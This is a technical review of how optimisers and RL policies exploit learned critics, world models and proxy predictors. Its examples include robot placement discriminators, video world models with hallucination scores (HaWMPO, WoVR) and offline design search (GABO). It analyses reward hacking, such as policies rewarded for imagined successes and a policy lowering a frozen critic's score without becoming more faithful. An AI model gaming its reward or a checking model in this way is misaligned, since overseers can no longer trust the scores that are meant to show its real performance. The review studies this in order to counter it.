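The researchers also compared the realism score with how far the object moved after release. For poses drawn at random from the prior, the correlation was $r = -0.147$, which was not statistically significant. For the planner's final poses it was $-0.278$, which was significant but weak, since the score accounted for less than 8% of the variation in movement.

This test may understate the discriminator's ability. The researchers left out objects that moved half a metre or more and scenes in which the discriminator accepted no pose, and excluding extreme cases tends to weaken a correlation. The discriminator might well tell a floating mug from a standing one but be poor at judging which of two reasonable poses is more stable.

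The discriminator's negative training examples help explain its errors. Moving a mug 5 cm sideways often leaves it in an ordinary position on the counter, yet training labels that scene as fake. Paxton and colleagues noticed that the discriminator usually avoided positions close to other objects unless the relation called for them, and suggested that the training process might be the cause. In one sequence, the robot was supposed to put a mug and then a bowl to the right of a box, and it stacked the bowl on top of the mug. The researchers count this as a valid placement, and it does satisfy the stated relation, though a user who wanted both items within reach might object.

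The random shifts are all between 2 and 15 cm, so they also leave out some kinds of failure. The discriminator gets no examples of an object that overlaps its neighbour by a few millimetres. It must also extrapolate to score a mug half a metre above the counter, though the pose prior keeps the search away from most such positions at the start.

Missing geometry caused the clearest mistakes. A single camera records only the near side of each object, and where part of an object was missing from the point cloud, the planner sometimes placed another object where it intersected the first or lacked proper support. On the real robot, the program that separates objects also mislabelled a few points around their edges. These points stayed behind when the planner moved an object in its imagined scene, and the planner occasionally placed things on top of them. The researchers reduced the problem by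 deleting a margin of points around every object. A more accurate discriminator would not have removed the stray points, because they were errors in its input.

The real-robot trials used eight household objects, with three attempts each on a bare table and three with a large cardboard box in the way. The planner found a motion in 23 of 24 attempts on the bare table and in 18 of 24 with the box, but many of these attempts ended in failed grasps. Once the robot had grasped an object, it placed it successfully in all 15 attempts on the bare table but in only 5 of 9 with the box, and the typical failure was the object falling off the box. The paper's summary gives this last rate as 60%, slightly more than its object-by-object counts imply. The researchers did not run the robot without the discriminator, so these trials show that the whole system can work but not how much the discriminator contributed.

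### Weighted sums and thresholds

The planner includes the critic's realism score as a weighted term in its cost and also requires the score to meet a minimum threshold. The threshold matters because a weighted sum lets a high goal score compensate for low realism. In the logarithmic form of Bayes' rule, a realism score close to 0 adds a very large penalty, but in the cost that Paxton and colleagues used, even the worst score adds only $\lambda_f$.

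Suppose a hovering mug has a realism score of 0.05 and a relation score of 1, while a standing mug scores 0.5 on both. With both weights set to 1, the objective that the planner minimises is 0.95 for the hovering mug and 1.00 for the standing mug, so the planner selects the hovering one. Raising the realism weight $\lambda_f$ to 100 changes these values to 95 and 50.5, so the planner selects the standing mug. Summing the logarithms of the scores would also favour the standing mug. A realism threshold of 0.3 rules out the hovering mug whatever the weights are.

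The ablation suggests that most of the improvement in stability came from the threshold. Reducing $\lambda_f$ from 100 to 1 lowered the number of stable scenes by only four, a difference too small to distinguish from chance with 100 scenes. Removing the discriminator, including its threshold, lowered it by another 42. But no version of the planner used the threshold without the weighted term, so the experiment cannot fully separate their effects.

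A threshold also makes the search less likely to exploit the critic's errors, because once a scene passes, raising its realism score further brings no reward. A weighted term keeps rewarding higher scores, which pushes the search towards scenes that the critic overrates. But someone has to choose the threshold. If it is too low, exploits pass, and if it is too high, the planner may find no scene that passes.

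### Ranking candidates from a generator

A critic can also rank a finished list of candidates. *StructDiffusion* (Liu, Du, Paxton and colleagues, 2022) does this for a harder task, in which a robot follows a written instruction to arrange several unfamiliar objects into a circle, line, tower or table setting.

A *diffusion model* generates the candidates. The researchers trained it by adding random noise to the poses (positions and orientations) of objects in finished arrangements and having it predict that noise. To create a new arrangement, the model starts with random poses for all the objects and repeatedly removes a little of the predicted noise. It learns to sample directly from $p(x \mid y)$, the distribution of arrangements $x$ that fit an instruction $y$, without combining a goal classifier and a critic.

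A *collision discriminator* then ranks the samples. It was trained on 100,000 pairs of objects to predict whether two objects collide, given only partial point clouds. It isn't used to generate the samples, so selection can exploit its errors only within a limited set of arrangements that are already likely under the diffusion model.

For comparison, Liu and colleagues built a planner that worked more like the 2021 system. It used the cross-entropy method to search for poses that raised the score of a *structure discriminator*, which assessed the whole arrangement together with the instruction. Starting this search from random poses gave no meaningful performance, so the researchers started it from the output of a generative model. One choice was a conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE), a simpler generator that produces all the poses in a single step. The simulated failures, as percentages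 averaged over the four structures, were:

| Method | Objects intersect | Objects move abnormally | Object not upright | Instruction not met | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model alone | 17.3 | 14.4 | 5.2 | 5.9 | 42.8 |
| Diffusion model with ranking | 6.4 | 17.6 | 4.5 | 3.7 | 32.2 |
| CVAE alone | 28.7 | 14.1 | 5.2 | 5.7 | 53.7 |
| CVAE with ranking | 20.1 | 12.6 | 3.2 | 3.5 | 39.4 |
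| CVAE with search | 17.3 | 13.1 | 5.7 | 6.9 | 43.1 |

Ranking reduced intersections in the diffusion model's arrangements by almost two thirds. Searching from the CVAE's output reduced them more, but its arrangements violated the instruction about twice as often, and its total was slightly worse. The two methods used different discriminators, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of searching rather than ranking. Liu and colleagues attribute the search's poor results to cases where each object's correct position depends on the others. In these cases, the discriminator's score gives ambiguous guidance and the search gets stuck.

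Abnormal movement rose from 14.4% to 17.6% when the researchers added ranking to the diffusion model. It was most common for circles, where the model sometimes placed objects beyond the edge of the table. A discriminator that compares only pairs of objects cannot detect this error. The increase may have occurred because ranking favours wider arrangements, which contain fewer collisions, or because some arrangements that would have failed through a collision failed in another way instead. The published figures are not enough to determine which explanation is correct.

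The researchers also tried using the collision discriminator's gradient to adjust the poses at every denoising step during generation. Success on towers and table settings improved at some guidance strengths, but success on circles fell from 65% to between 58% and 61%, and they saw no clear advantage overall. On a real robot, the system with ranking completed 11 of 21 arrangements. Grasping and motion planning caused most of the failures.

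### Later placement systems

Later researchers mostly kept the generator and made less use of the learned critic. In *Shelving, Stacking, Hanging*, Simeonov, Goyal and colleagues (2023) trained a diffusion model to propose several poses for one object, such as a book going into a partly filled shelf. A separate success classifier scored the proposals, and the robot used the highest-scoring one. The classifier had learned to distinguish demonstrated placements from random perturbations of them, which were much like the fakes from 2021. It therefore assessed the goal and physical plausibility together.

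On five simulated tasks, a better generator of candidate placements raised the success rate more than ranking the candidates with a classifier did. *Disentangled Point Diffusion for Precise Object Placement* (He, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports that the earlier system succeeded 83% of the time on average without its classifier and 88% with it. The paper's own generator, which first picks a rough location and then predicts where each point of the object should end up, succeeded 97% of the time without a classifier.

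*AnyPlace*, a 2025 system, uses a vision-language model to pick the approximate location and a second model, trained on synthetic data, to predict a precise pose there. It also isn't built around a search over a weighted pair of classifiers.

Robot grasping, a closely related problem, offers a better way to make negatives. *GraspGen* (2025) found that its diffusion model proposed some grasps in which the gripper slightly overlapped the object. *GraspGen* ran the trained generator on the training objects, tested the resulting grasps in simulation, and trained a discriminator on the outcomes. The discriminator learns from the generator's own mistakes, including the small overlaps that random shifts of at least 2 cm would miss. Because the simulator labels every grasp as a success or a failure, the method also avoids the problem in VICE, where the policy's successes become negatives.

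Nadeau, Rogel and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Stable Placements via Physics-guided Diffusion Models*, replaced the learned critic with a physical calculation. They describe the 2021 discriminator as judging placements by appearance. Their method computes how much force each point on a structure can withstand before anything moves, and steers the diffusion model towards placements that rest on the strongest points. A final test rejects any placement that overlaps another object or leaves the forces unbalanced. The calculation needs the shapes, masses and friction of all the objects, information that a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen does not have.

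Even this calculated score can favour placements that overlap the structure. Across familiar and unfamiliar scenes, steering raised the share of stable placements among those without overlaps from 84% to 96%. But the share of all placements that were valid fell from 74% to 72%, which implies that overlaps roughly doubled, from about 12% of placements to 25%. The score is higher when points on the object are close to strong points on the structure, and sinking the object into the surface can bring them closer. Nadeau and colleagues point out that a point cloud does not describe an object's volume. The final test can reject the overlapping placements, but the planner then has to generate more candidates.

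## Training robots inside a learned video model with a hallucination score

The placement planners start from a real scene captured by a camera and simulate one change to it. Other robotics researchers train a whole policy inside a world model, using a video model to generate what the camera would see after each action. The policy can then practise thousands of attempts without damaging the robot or its surroundings. The risk is that it earns reward for generated events that would not happen in reality.

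### How a policy profits from an invented event

Most of the systems below train a *vision-language-action model*, a network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot motions. It first learns to imitate human demonstrations. Reinforcement learning then continues inside the world model:

1. The policy receives the latest frames and outputs a short sequence of motions, often eight.
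2. The video model generates the frames that should follow.
3. A reward model judges from the generated frames whether the robot has completed the task.
4. The policy carries on from the generated frames. After a batch of attempts, the training algorithm makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely.

Suppose the gripper closes just beside a cup. A real gripper would miss it. If the video model generates frames in which the gripper lifts the cup anyway, the reward model correctly classifies those frames as showing the cup in the gripper, and the policy learns to close the gripper in the wrong place.

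*WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) defines *hallucination* as a systematic mismatch between imagined and real outcomes, and gives two reasons why it gets worse during training. The video model builds on its own frames, so small early errors grow. As the policy changes, its actions also drift away from those in the video model's training data. In the paper's training runs, the imagined success rate could keep rising while success in the actual test environment lagged behind.

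The problem is as old as the modern form of the method. In *World Models* (2018), Ha and Schmidhuber trained a small controller to dodge fireballs inside a learned imitation of the video game Doom, with survival time as the score. In early versions, the controller found ways of moving that kept the imagined monsters from firing, and could even make a fireball vanish as it formed. Ha and Schmidhuber's remedy was to raise the world model's "temperature", which makes its predictions more random. The average scores were:

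| Temperature | Score in the world model | Score in the actual game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random play scored 210 in the actual game, so the controllers with the best imagined scores had learned nothing useful. Adding randomness to the imagined game made the tricks unreliable, but too much made the game too hard to learn from.

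### Penalties for unfamiliar plans

A year later, *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders* (Boney, Di Palo and colleagues, 2019) gave a planner something close to a plausibility critic. The paper describes planning with a learned model as an adversarial attack by the planner on its own model. In one example, a planner had to raise the output of a simulated chemical reactor from 100 to 130 kmol per hour by adjusting three valves. It changed the valve settings abruptly, the process departed far from the model's predictions, and the pressure exceeded its 300 kPa limit.

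Their critic is a *denoising autoencoder*, a network that receives data with random noise added and learns to restore the original. They trained it on the same past experience as the world model. If $G$ is the predicted total reward of a plan, and $x_\tau$ is a short window of its observations and actions, the planner maximises

$$G_{\text{reg}} = G - \alpha \sum_\tau \lVert g(x_\tau) - x_\tau \rVert^2,$$

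where $g$ is the autoencoder and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The autoencoder leaves a familiar window almost unchanged, so the penalty is small. It changes an unfamiliar one more, and the penalty grows. The term stands in for the $\log p(x)$ of Bayes' rule. In theory, the correction $g(x) - x$ points in the direction in which the data become more probable.

The benefit depended on the optimiser and the task. On Half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, the penalty raised the average return of the cross-entropy method from 10,955 to 12,967, with a spread of about 3,000 around each figure. A gradient-based optimiser, which follows the model's slopes, failed completely without the penalty and reached 12,796 with it. On the much simpler task of balancing a pole on a cart, the penalty made no noticeable difference because the planner stayed in familiar states.

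Boney and colleagues recognised that a planner might exploit the critic too, but argued that it would not exploit a denoising autoencoder, because this learns the slope of the log-probability and not just its value. The argument is incomplete, because the planner still lowers the penalty by finding windows that the autoencoder barely changes, and training does not guarantee that all such windows are familiar. In the Half-cheetah test, at least, even the gradient-based optimiser did not find a damaging window.

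### Four measures of a bad prediction

*HaWMPO* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, September 2026) applies a critic to generated video. Its world model is Wan2.2, an open video generator with 5 billion parameters, adapted to take robot actions as input. At each step, the model receives eight actions and five frames, one from the start of the attempt and the four most recent, and generates the next eight frames. The system extends WoVR, whose reward model is a small image classifier that signals success when its output reaches 0.5.

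The critic, which Chen and colleagues call a hallucination-aware model, scores each clip of eight frames. To make its training data, they took recordings of successful and failed attempts, had the video model predict each clip from the recorded actions, and scored the prediction on four measures:

- the similarity between predicted and real frames in the features of DINOv3, a general-purpose image network
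- the agreement between their depths, meaning the distances of surfaces from the camera
- the agreement between the movements in the two clips
- the visual quality of the predicted frames according to MUSIQ, a network that rates images without a reference

They rescaled each measure to a value $q^{(m)}$ between 0 and 1, where 1 is best, and defined the target score as

$$h^* = 1 - \frac{1}{4}\sum_{m=1}^{4} q^{(m)}.$$

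The critic learned to predict $h^*$ from the generated clip, the actions, the current camera image and the first image of the attempt. It needs no recording of what really happened, so it can also score imagined attempts. Because the training data include failed attempts, an accurately predicted failure counts as a good prediction. The critic learned from the mistakes of the model it checks, whereas the scene discriminator learned from randomly shifted objects.

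Chen and colleagues then compared the critic's scores with human labels on 50 clips, 18 of them labelled as hallucinated. They used AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen hallucinated clip gets a worse score than a randomly chosen faithful one, which would be 0.5 for guessing.

| Score | AUROC | 95% interval | Needs the real recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image quality alone | 0.31 | 0.14–0.48 | No |
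| Depth agreement alone | 0.89 | 0.79–0.97 | Yes |
| Movement agreement alone | 0.89 | 0.79–0.96 | Yes |
| Image similarity alone | 0.91 | 0.82–0.97 | Yes |
| Full critic | 0.94 | 0.86–0.99 | No |

On these clips, the better-looking predictions were more often false, so judging by image quality did worse than guessing. The critic was more accurate than the three comparisons with real recordings, but the difference is well within the uncertainty. Its practical advantage is that it reaches similar accuracy without a recording.

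Chen and colleagues conclude that image quality should not be used to judge hallucinations, yet it makes up a quarter of the critic's training target. Under the formula, a perfectly sharp clip that does as badly as possible on the other three measures has a target of only 0.75, while a blurred but accurate clip has a target of 0.25.

### Results in simulation and on a robot

During reinforcement learning, the critic's score $H$ reduces the reward $R$ for each clip:

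$$\hat R = (1 - \alpha H)\,R.$$

Chen and colleagues tested this on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of household manipulation tasks, using the suites called Spatial, Goal and Object. Each policy started from a single demonstration per task and trained for 200 steps in the world model. They compared it with WMPO, an earlier method that uses a video world model without a critic, and with a reduced version of WoVR whose world model stays fixed. The success rates, in per cent, were:

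| Method | Spatial | Object | Goal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 61.5 | 36.3 | 48.2 | 48.7 |
| WMPO | 67.8 | 48.0 | 54.6 | 56.8 |
| Reduced WoVR | 69.2 | 49.6 | 64.0 | 60.9 |
| HaWMPO | 77.2 | 52.2 | 61.6 | 63.7 |

The researchers also removed the critic from their own system. After 200 steps, the results without it are identical to those of the reduced WoVR, so both comparisons appear to use the same runs. With $\alpha = 0.3$, the critic raised scores by 8.0 points on Spatial and 2.6 on Object, and lowered them by 2.4 on Goal. If each figure rests on 500 test episodes, a common number for a LIBERO suite, chance would often produce differences of 3 points. Only the gain on Spatial clearly exceeds that. The gain there was 11.6 points after 80 steps and 9.8 after 120. The paper doesn't report how much results vary between training runs.

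On Object, success without the critic rose to 54.2% after 120 steps and then fell to 49.6%. With the critic, it stayed between 52.2% and 52.8%. The fall looks like over-optimisation, which the critic may have prevented, but the changes are small enough to be chance.

The best $\alpha$ depended on the task. A value of 0.3 worked best on Spatial and Object, and 0.1 gave the slowest improvement everywhere. On Goal, where Chen and colleagues observed more severe hallucination, $\alpha = 1$ raised success to 66.2%, which is 2.2 points higher than training without the critic. They state in one place that they chose $\alpha$ separately for each suite, and in another that they fixed it at 0.3 for fairness. The 61.6% they report for Goal matches the fixed value. Someone training a robot for a new task would have to choose $\alpha$ without knowing which value does best in the test.

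Chen and colleagues tested each method 20 times on each of two tasks with a physical G1 robot. The robot put a tissue into a box in 15 trials with the starting policy, 16 with WoVR and 17 with HaWMPO. For hanging headphones on a stand, the counts were 12, 13 and 15. Over 40 trials each, HaWMPO succeeded three more times than WoVR, too small a difference to distinguish from luck. Chen and colleagues call the evidence preliminary.

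### What the penalty does to the training signal

The reward formula has consequences that the experiments do not isolate. The calculations below follow from the paper's equations, but the paper does not report them. For simplicity, they give each attempt a single reward $R$, which is 1 for an apparent success and 0 for a failure.

With $\alpha = 0.3$ and a hallucination score of $H = 0.9$, the reward for a success invented by the video model is $1 - 0.3 \times 0.9 = 0.73$. The policy therefore still gets much more reward for an invented success than for an accurately predicted failure, for which the reward is 0.

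The next step of the algorithm can remove even this modest penalty. HaWMPO uses *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which runs a group of attempts in parallel, eight in this case, and compares each reward with the rest of the group. An attempt's *advantage* is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Actions with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If all apparent successes in a group have the same $H$, every reward is multiplied by the same factor $c = 1 - \alpha H$, and

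$$A_i = \frac{cR_i - c\bar R}{c\,\mathrm{sd}(R)} = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{\mathrm{sd}(R)}.$$

The penalty cancels completely in some groups, such as one with a single apparent success and seven failures. The success has an advantage of about 2.5 whether it is genuine or invented, even when $\alpha = 1$ and $H = 0.9$ and its reward is only 0.1. Hard tasks, on which the policy seldom succeeds, would produce many such groups.

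The critic does make a difference when a group contains both kinds of success. Suppose that four of the eight attempts fail, two succeed genuinely with $H = 0.1$, and two succeed only in the video model's imagination, with $H = 0.9$. The advantages are then:

| $\alpha$ | Genuine success | Invented success | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.94 | 0.94 | −0.94 |
| 0.3 | 1.18 | 0.66 | −0.92 |
| 1 | 1.61 | −0.37 | −0.62 |

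With a penalty of 0.3, training still reinforces invented successes, though less than genuine ones. With a penalty of 1, it discourages invented successes, but only if the group contains better-scoring attempts. This might explain why Goal, which had more severe hallucinations, benefited from the stronger penalty.

### Whether the policy can learn to fool the critic

A policy trained with HaWMPO can raise its reward by lowering the critic's hallucination score for a success, whether or not the success becomes more faithful. Lowering the score for an invented success from 0.9 to 0.1 raises the reward from 0.73 to 0.97 when $\alpha = 0.3$, and from 0.1 to 0.9 when $\alpha = 1$. A stronger penalty therefore also increases the reward for exploiting the critic's errors.

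Chen and colleagues train the critic before reinforcement learning and never update it, and they report no test of whether the policy learns to exploit the critic's errors. The comparison with human labels does not show whether this happens, because it measures the critic's average accuracy on 50 clips, not its accuracy on the clips that an optimised policy produces. They acknowledge that training the critic and the world model separately may limit how well the system adapts during reinforcement learning.

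A researcher could test this directly in the LIBERO simulator by taking a fully trained policy's imagined successes, executing the same actions, and checking whether the critic still gives the false successes high scores. If the critic's AUROC fell from 0.94 towards 0.5 over training, the policy would have learned to produce false successes that the critic misses.

Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar check on the world model itself in *WoVR+*. They sampled actions from an exploring policy, executed them in a simulator, and compared the true frames with the predicted ones. In the main camera view, their video model's perceptual error was 0.206 on these actions, compared with 0.148 on actions from recorded demonstrations. The two sets of clips differ, which may explain part of the gap, but one would expect predictions to get worse once a policy leaves the training data.

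Even an accurate hallucination score would not flag a plausible failure, such as a correct prediction of the robot putting down the wrong object.

### Shorter imagined runs and an updated world model

Jiang and colleagues try to prevent hallucinations instead of scoring them. Their first measure in WoVR is to shorten some imagined runs by starting them from recorded frames shortly before the point where the original policy typically fails. If a robot usually fails while releasing an object, a run from the beginning would require the video model to generate the approach and the grasp first, and errors would accumulate before the release.

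The second measure updates the world model. The researchers train it on 1,500 attempts by the original policy, improve the policy in imagination, record 1,000 attempts by the improved policy, and train the world model further on those. This resembles VICE's repeated retraining of its classifier, but it corrects the simulator instead of the reward. The researchers do this update only once in their experiments, so the policy can still drift between updates.

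They tested the two measures separately on the Spatial and Object suites:

| Version | Average success |
|---|---|
| Starting policy | 50.0% |
| World model trained on 1,500 attempts by the original policy | 75.8% |
| World model trained on 2,500 attempts by the original policy | 77.5% |
| Updated world model, all runs from the beginning | 79.7% |
| Both measures | 82.5% |

Another 1,000 attempts by the original policy added 1.7 points, while 1,000 by the improved policy added 6.7, so the source of the data mattered more than the amount. After the researchers updated the world model, imagined success also matched success in the test environment more closely.

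Across four LIBERO suites, WoVR raised average success from 40.5% to 69.5%, compared with 50.9% for WMPO. In tests on two physical robots, with three tasks each and 30 trials per task, WoVR raised average success from 51.1% to 80.0% on one and from 15.5% to 28.9% on the other.

The full WoVR scored 84.2% on Spatial, 80.8% on Object and 77.4% on Goal, well above HaWMPO on all three. The training set-ups differ, so these scores do not show that updating the world model works better than a critic. WoVR's own version without the update reached 76.2% on Object, while the reduced WoVR in Chen and colleagues' experiments reached 49.6%. Chen and colleagues expect the benefits of the update and the critic to add up, but they did not test the two together.

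WoVR+ extends the shorter runs to long tasks. Its experiments do not update the world model to match the policy. In the hardest task, a two-armed robot had to position a box, put a phone in it, turn the lid over and close it, which takes about 700 control steps. Zhou and colleagues replayed recorded attempts in their world model. When the model generated a whole attempt from the beginning, it increasingly overestimated how often the robot completed the later stages, and objects drifted or disappeared. Starting each stage from recorded frames made the estimates more accurate.

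They then trained the policy on the four stages separately, with a success classifier for each, and tested it on the whole task in 20 trials. Success rose from 30% to 75%. Training on complete imagined runs reached 50% with a reward only at the end, and 55% with a reward for each stage.

The improvement reflects both less hallucination and more practice on the final stage. In another version, Zhou and colleagues kept the short runs but practised each stage only as often as full runs had reached it. Success on the whole task dropped to 20%, mainly because the robot completed the final stage in only 4 of the 18 trials that reached it. With equal practice on every stage, it completed the final stage in 15 of the 16 trials that reached it.

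WoVR+ also changes how the policy explores. Reinforcement learning tries out variations by adding noise to the actions. Independent noise on every motion makes the arm jitter, and the video model predicts jittery motion poorly. Zhou and colleagues add the same noise to all the motions in a short sequence, so the arm deviates smoothly. On one simulated task, success rose from 79% to 93% after 50 updates with the shared noise, but ended at 77% with independent noise.

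### Reward models in an unfamiliar world

All these systems train the world model on the tasks that the robot will later practise. In *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried to do without such data. They trained a video model on 90 LIBERO tasks, then used it to improve policies on four suites it had not been trained on. This makes hallucinations more likely. Like WoVR, they showed the video model the first frame at every step to keep the scene stable. In unfamiliar scenes, the model sometimes copied that frame too faithfully, and an object that the robot had already moved reappeared in its old place. Wang and colleagues reduced these "ghosts" by adding more noise to the first frame as the run progressed.

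They then compared reward models inside this world model, changing nothing else. The starting policy succeeded 43.4% of the time on average. The second column is for a world model also trained on ten demonstrations from each new suite.

| Reward model | No data from the new tasks | Ten demonstrations per suite |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on ten demonstrations | 31.7% | 40.0% |
| Robometer | 50.6% | 53.2% |
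| Qwen3-VL | 49.4% | 54.5% |
| Qwen3-VL with a repeat check | 52.3% | 57.1% |

Reinforcement learning with the small classifier made the policy worse. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the classifier overfitting to clean demonstrations and misjudging the world model's imperfect videos. A success threshold of 0.9 also rejected nearly every attempt, so they lowered it to 0.5. Qwen3-VL, a general vision-language model with no training on these tasks, did about as well as Robometer, which had trained on robot videos that included the benchmark.

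But a good reward model could not make up for a poor world model. On Object, where the generated video was worst, Qwen3-VL with the repeat check improved the policy by only 0.8 points. The gain grew to 13.8 points after the world model trained on the ten demonstrations, and to 33.4 after it trained on 500 attempts at the new tasks.

The repeat check tests for hallucination without an additional network. A video model starts each prediction from random noise. When Qwen3-VL labels a video a success, the system generates the video again from the same actions but with fresh noise. If the second video shows a failure, the system sets the attempt's advantage to zero. A lone hallucinated success that fails the check contributes nothing to the policy update, whereas HaWMPO's discount would leave its full advantage in place. The check adds about 30% to video generation time. It helped most on long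 tasks, where it raised the success rate from 30.8% to 35.8% with the first world model and from 30.8% to 36.6% with the second.

Like Ha and Schmidhuber's temperature setting, the check removes the benefit of exploits that depend on a lucky random sample. It misses hallucinations that the video model repeats. If the model always shows the cup rising when the gripper closes beside it, both videos show a success and the policy receives the full reward.

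## Design search against a frozen predictor with a source critic

The robotics researchers could run an improved policy, record what happened and correct their models. Chemists and engineers often lack that option, because every test means synthesising a molecule or building a machine. *Offline model-based optimisation* is the search for a better design using only measurements that already exist. A researcher fits a predictor $f_\theta$ to past designs and their measured scores, freezes it, and runs an optimiser to find

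$$x^* = \arg\max_x f_\theta(x).$$

The predictor's output is the proxy score. The true outcome becomes known only when someone tests the chosen design.

### Why the predicted best design is often a poor one

In *Conditioning by adaptive sampling for robust design*, Brookes, Park and Listgarten (2019) illustrated the problem with a single variable. They defined a true score with two humps and trained a neural network on noisy samples from half the range. Beyond the samples, the true score fell rapidly to zero while the network's prediction kept rising. An optimiser would therefore move away from the data towards worse designs.

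Real designs have dozens or hundreds of variables, which makes this more likely. *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) points out that valid designs may occupy only a thin region of the input space. The search can easily leave that region, as it did with the fooling images.

Making the predictor more accurate on average does not necessarily improve the search. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews proofs that some functions are easy to learn and optimise, but impossible to optimise from samples alone. In one class of functions with values between 0 and 1, a learner can predict almost every value well. Yet no algorithm with a realistic number of samples can guarantee a result much closer than 0.5 to the minimum, because the samples almost never contain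 the details that determine where the minimum lies. Qian and colleagues also prove that, for some standard algorithms, the predictor needs to be accurate only at the points the optimiser visits, though in practice nobody knows those points in advance.

### What the source critic measures

*Generative Adversarial Model-Based Optimization via Source Critic Regularization* (Yao, Gardner and colleagues, 2024) leaves the predictor unchanged and adds a plausibility critic. The search works on lists of numbers $z$. For molecules, DNA and proteins, these lists come from an autoencoder, a network that compresses a design into numbers and turns those numbers back into a design. Other designs, such as a robot's dimensions, are already numerical.

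The *source critic* $c$ gives each design a score. Its training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{z' \sim P}[c(z')] - \mathbb{E}_{z \sim Q}[c(z)],$$

where $P$ is the distribution of past designs and $Q$ that of the optimiser's proposals. Past designs therefore tend to score high and proposals low. A limit on the critic's weights keeps its output from changing too steeply between similar designs. The output is not a probability, so unlike an ordinary discriminator's, it does not level off near 0 or 1 when the two groups are easy to separate.

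With the trained critic $c^*$, the optimiser's task becomes

$$\text{minimise } -f_\theta(z) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{z' \in P}[c^*(z')] - c^*(z) \le 0.$$

A new design must score at least as high with the critic as the average past design. This test is strict, because about half of the past designs would fail it if their scores were spread evenly around the average.

### How the algorithm sets the penalty

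The constraint is hard to enforce directly, so Yao and colleagues convert it into a penalty of strength $\lambda$:

$$\mathcal{L}(z;\lambda) = -f_\theta(z) + \lambda\big[\mathbb{E}_{z' \in P}[c^*(z')] - c^*(z)\big].$$

The placement planner used fixed weights, but here an algorithm recomputes $\lambda$ in every round. It writes $\lambda = \alpha/(1-\alpha)$, so that $\alpha = 0$ ignores the critic and values near 1 almost ignore the predictor, and then takes four steps:

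1. It draws random designs $z$ from a standard bell-shaped distribution, which the autoencoder's training makes a rough match for the past data.
2. For each of 200 values of $\alpha$, it finds the sampled design $\hat z$ with the smallest value of $\lVert (1-\alpha)\nabla f_\theta(z) + \alpha \nabla c(z) \rVert$. A value near zero means that the predictor and the critic pull the design in opposite directions about equally, as they would at the best design for that $\alpha$.
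3. It rejects $\alpha$ if even this smallest value exceeds a fixed limit.
4. Among the remaining values, it keeps the $\alpha$ with the largest $-(1-\alpha) f_\theta(\hat z) + \alpha\big[\mathbb{E}_{z' \in P}[c(z')] - c(\hat z)\big]$.

The last step comes from duality theory. For any $\lambda$, the minimum of $\mathcal{L}$ is a lower bound on the values of $-f_\theta$ that the constraint allows, so the $\lambda$ with the highest minimum gives the tightest bound.

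However, step 4 maximises $(1-\alpha)\mathcal{L}$ instead of $\mathcal{L}$. The paper presents this as a rewriting of the same problem, but the two can have different solutions because the multiplier changes with $\alpha$. Adding 10 to every predicted score would leave the best $\lambda$ for the original problem unchanged, but would push the algorithm towards a larger $\alpha$. The strength it chooses therefore depends partly on where zero lies on the score's scale. Researchers still have to choose the limit in step 3.

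### One round of the search

The main version of the method, GABO, uses Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the scores obtained so far and uses it to choose promising designs to try next. GABO begins with 64 designs spread evenly over the space and trains the critic to separate them from the past designs. Each later round has five steps:

1. The optimiser updates its statistical model with all the designs and penalised scores so far.
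2. It proposes 64 new designs.
3. The algorithm recomputes $\alpha$.
4. Each new design receives the penalised score $-\mathcal{L}(z;\lambda)$.
5. In every fourth round, the critic trains again, with the newest 64 designs as negatives.

After 32 rounds there are 2,048 candidates, and those with the highest penalised scores receive true evaluation. The final ranking compares scores from different rounds directly, even though the rounds used different versions of the critic and different penalty strengths.

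Like VICE, GABO uses the optimiser's own proposals as negatives, so it also risks mislabelling good ones. When the method could submit only one design, retraining the critic still gave better results than training it once on five of eight tasks, and worse results on the other three. With 128 submissions, retraining made little difference.

### Benchmark results

The eight tasks were to maximise:

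- a standard two-variable test function (Branin)
- a molecule's preference for oil over water, with deductions for rings and difficult synthesis (LogP)
- the binding of an eight-letter DNA sequence to a protein (TF-Bind-8)
- a protein's fluorescence (GFP)
- gene expression from a DNA sequence (UTR)
- a biological response to a molecule (ChEMBL)
- the performance of a four-legged robot's body (D'Kitty)
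- the accuracy of patients' doses of the drug warfarin

Yao and colleagues compared GABO with 14 existing methods over ten runs. These are the average true scores when each method submitted one design. "COM" is the method of Trabucco and colleagues.

| Task | Best past design | Bayesian optimisation, no critic | COM | GABO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branin | −13.0 | −11.0 | −3,099 | −2.6 |
| LogP | 11.3 | −52.5 | 30.8 | 21.3 |
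| TF-Bind-8 | 0.439 | 0.586 | 0.439 | 0.570 |
| GFP | 3.53 | 1.43 | 3.62 | 3.60 |
| UTR | 7.12 | 5.65 | 6.65 | 7.51 |
| ChEMBL | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| D'Kitty | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| Warfarin | −0.19 | 0.16 | 0.72 | 0.60 |

GABO had the best average rank, 3.8, ahead of COM at 5.5. When each method made 128 submissions and only the best counted, GABO's average rank was 3.0 and the next best was 4.6. But with one submission, GABO came first only on Branin, and COM beat it on five of the eight tasks. COM's average rank was still worse because it placed badly on tasks such as Branin and TF-Bind-8. The results also varied widely between runs, and GABO's standard deviation on LogP, 33.2, was larger than its average score.

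For GFP, UTR and ChEMBL, the "true" score came from another learned model, trained on a larger hidden dataset, so a design that exploited that model would count as a success.

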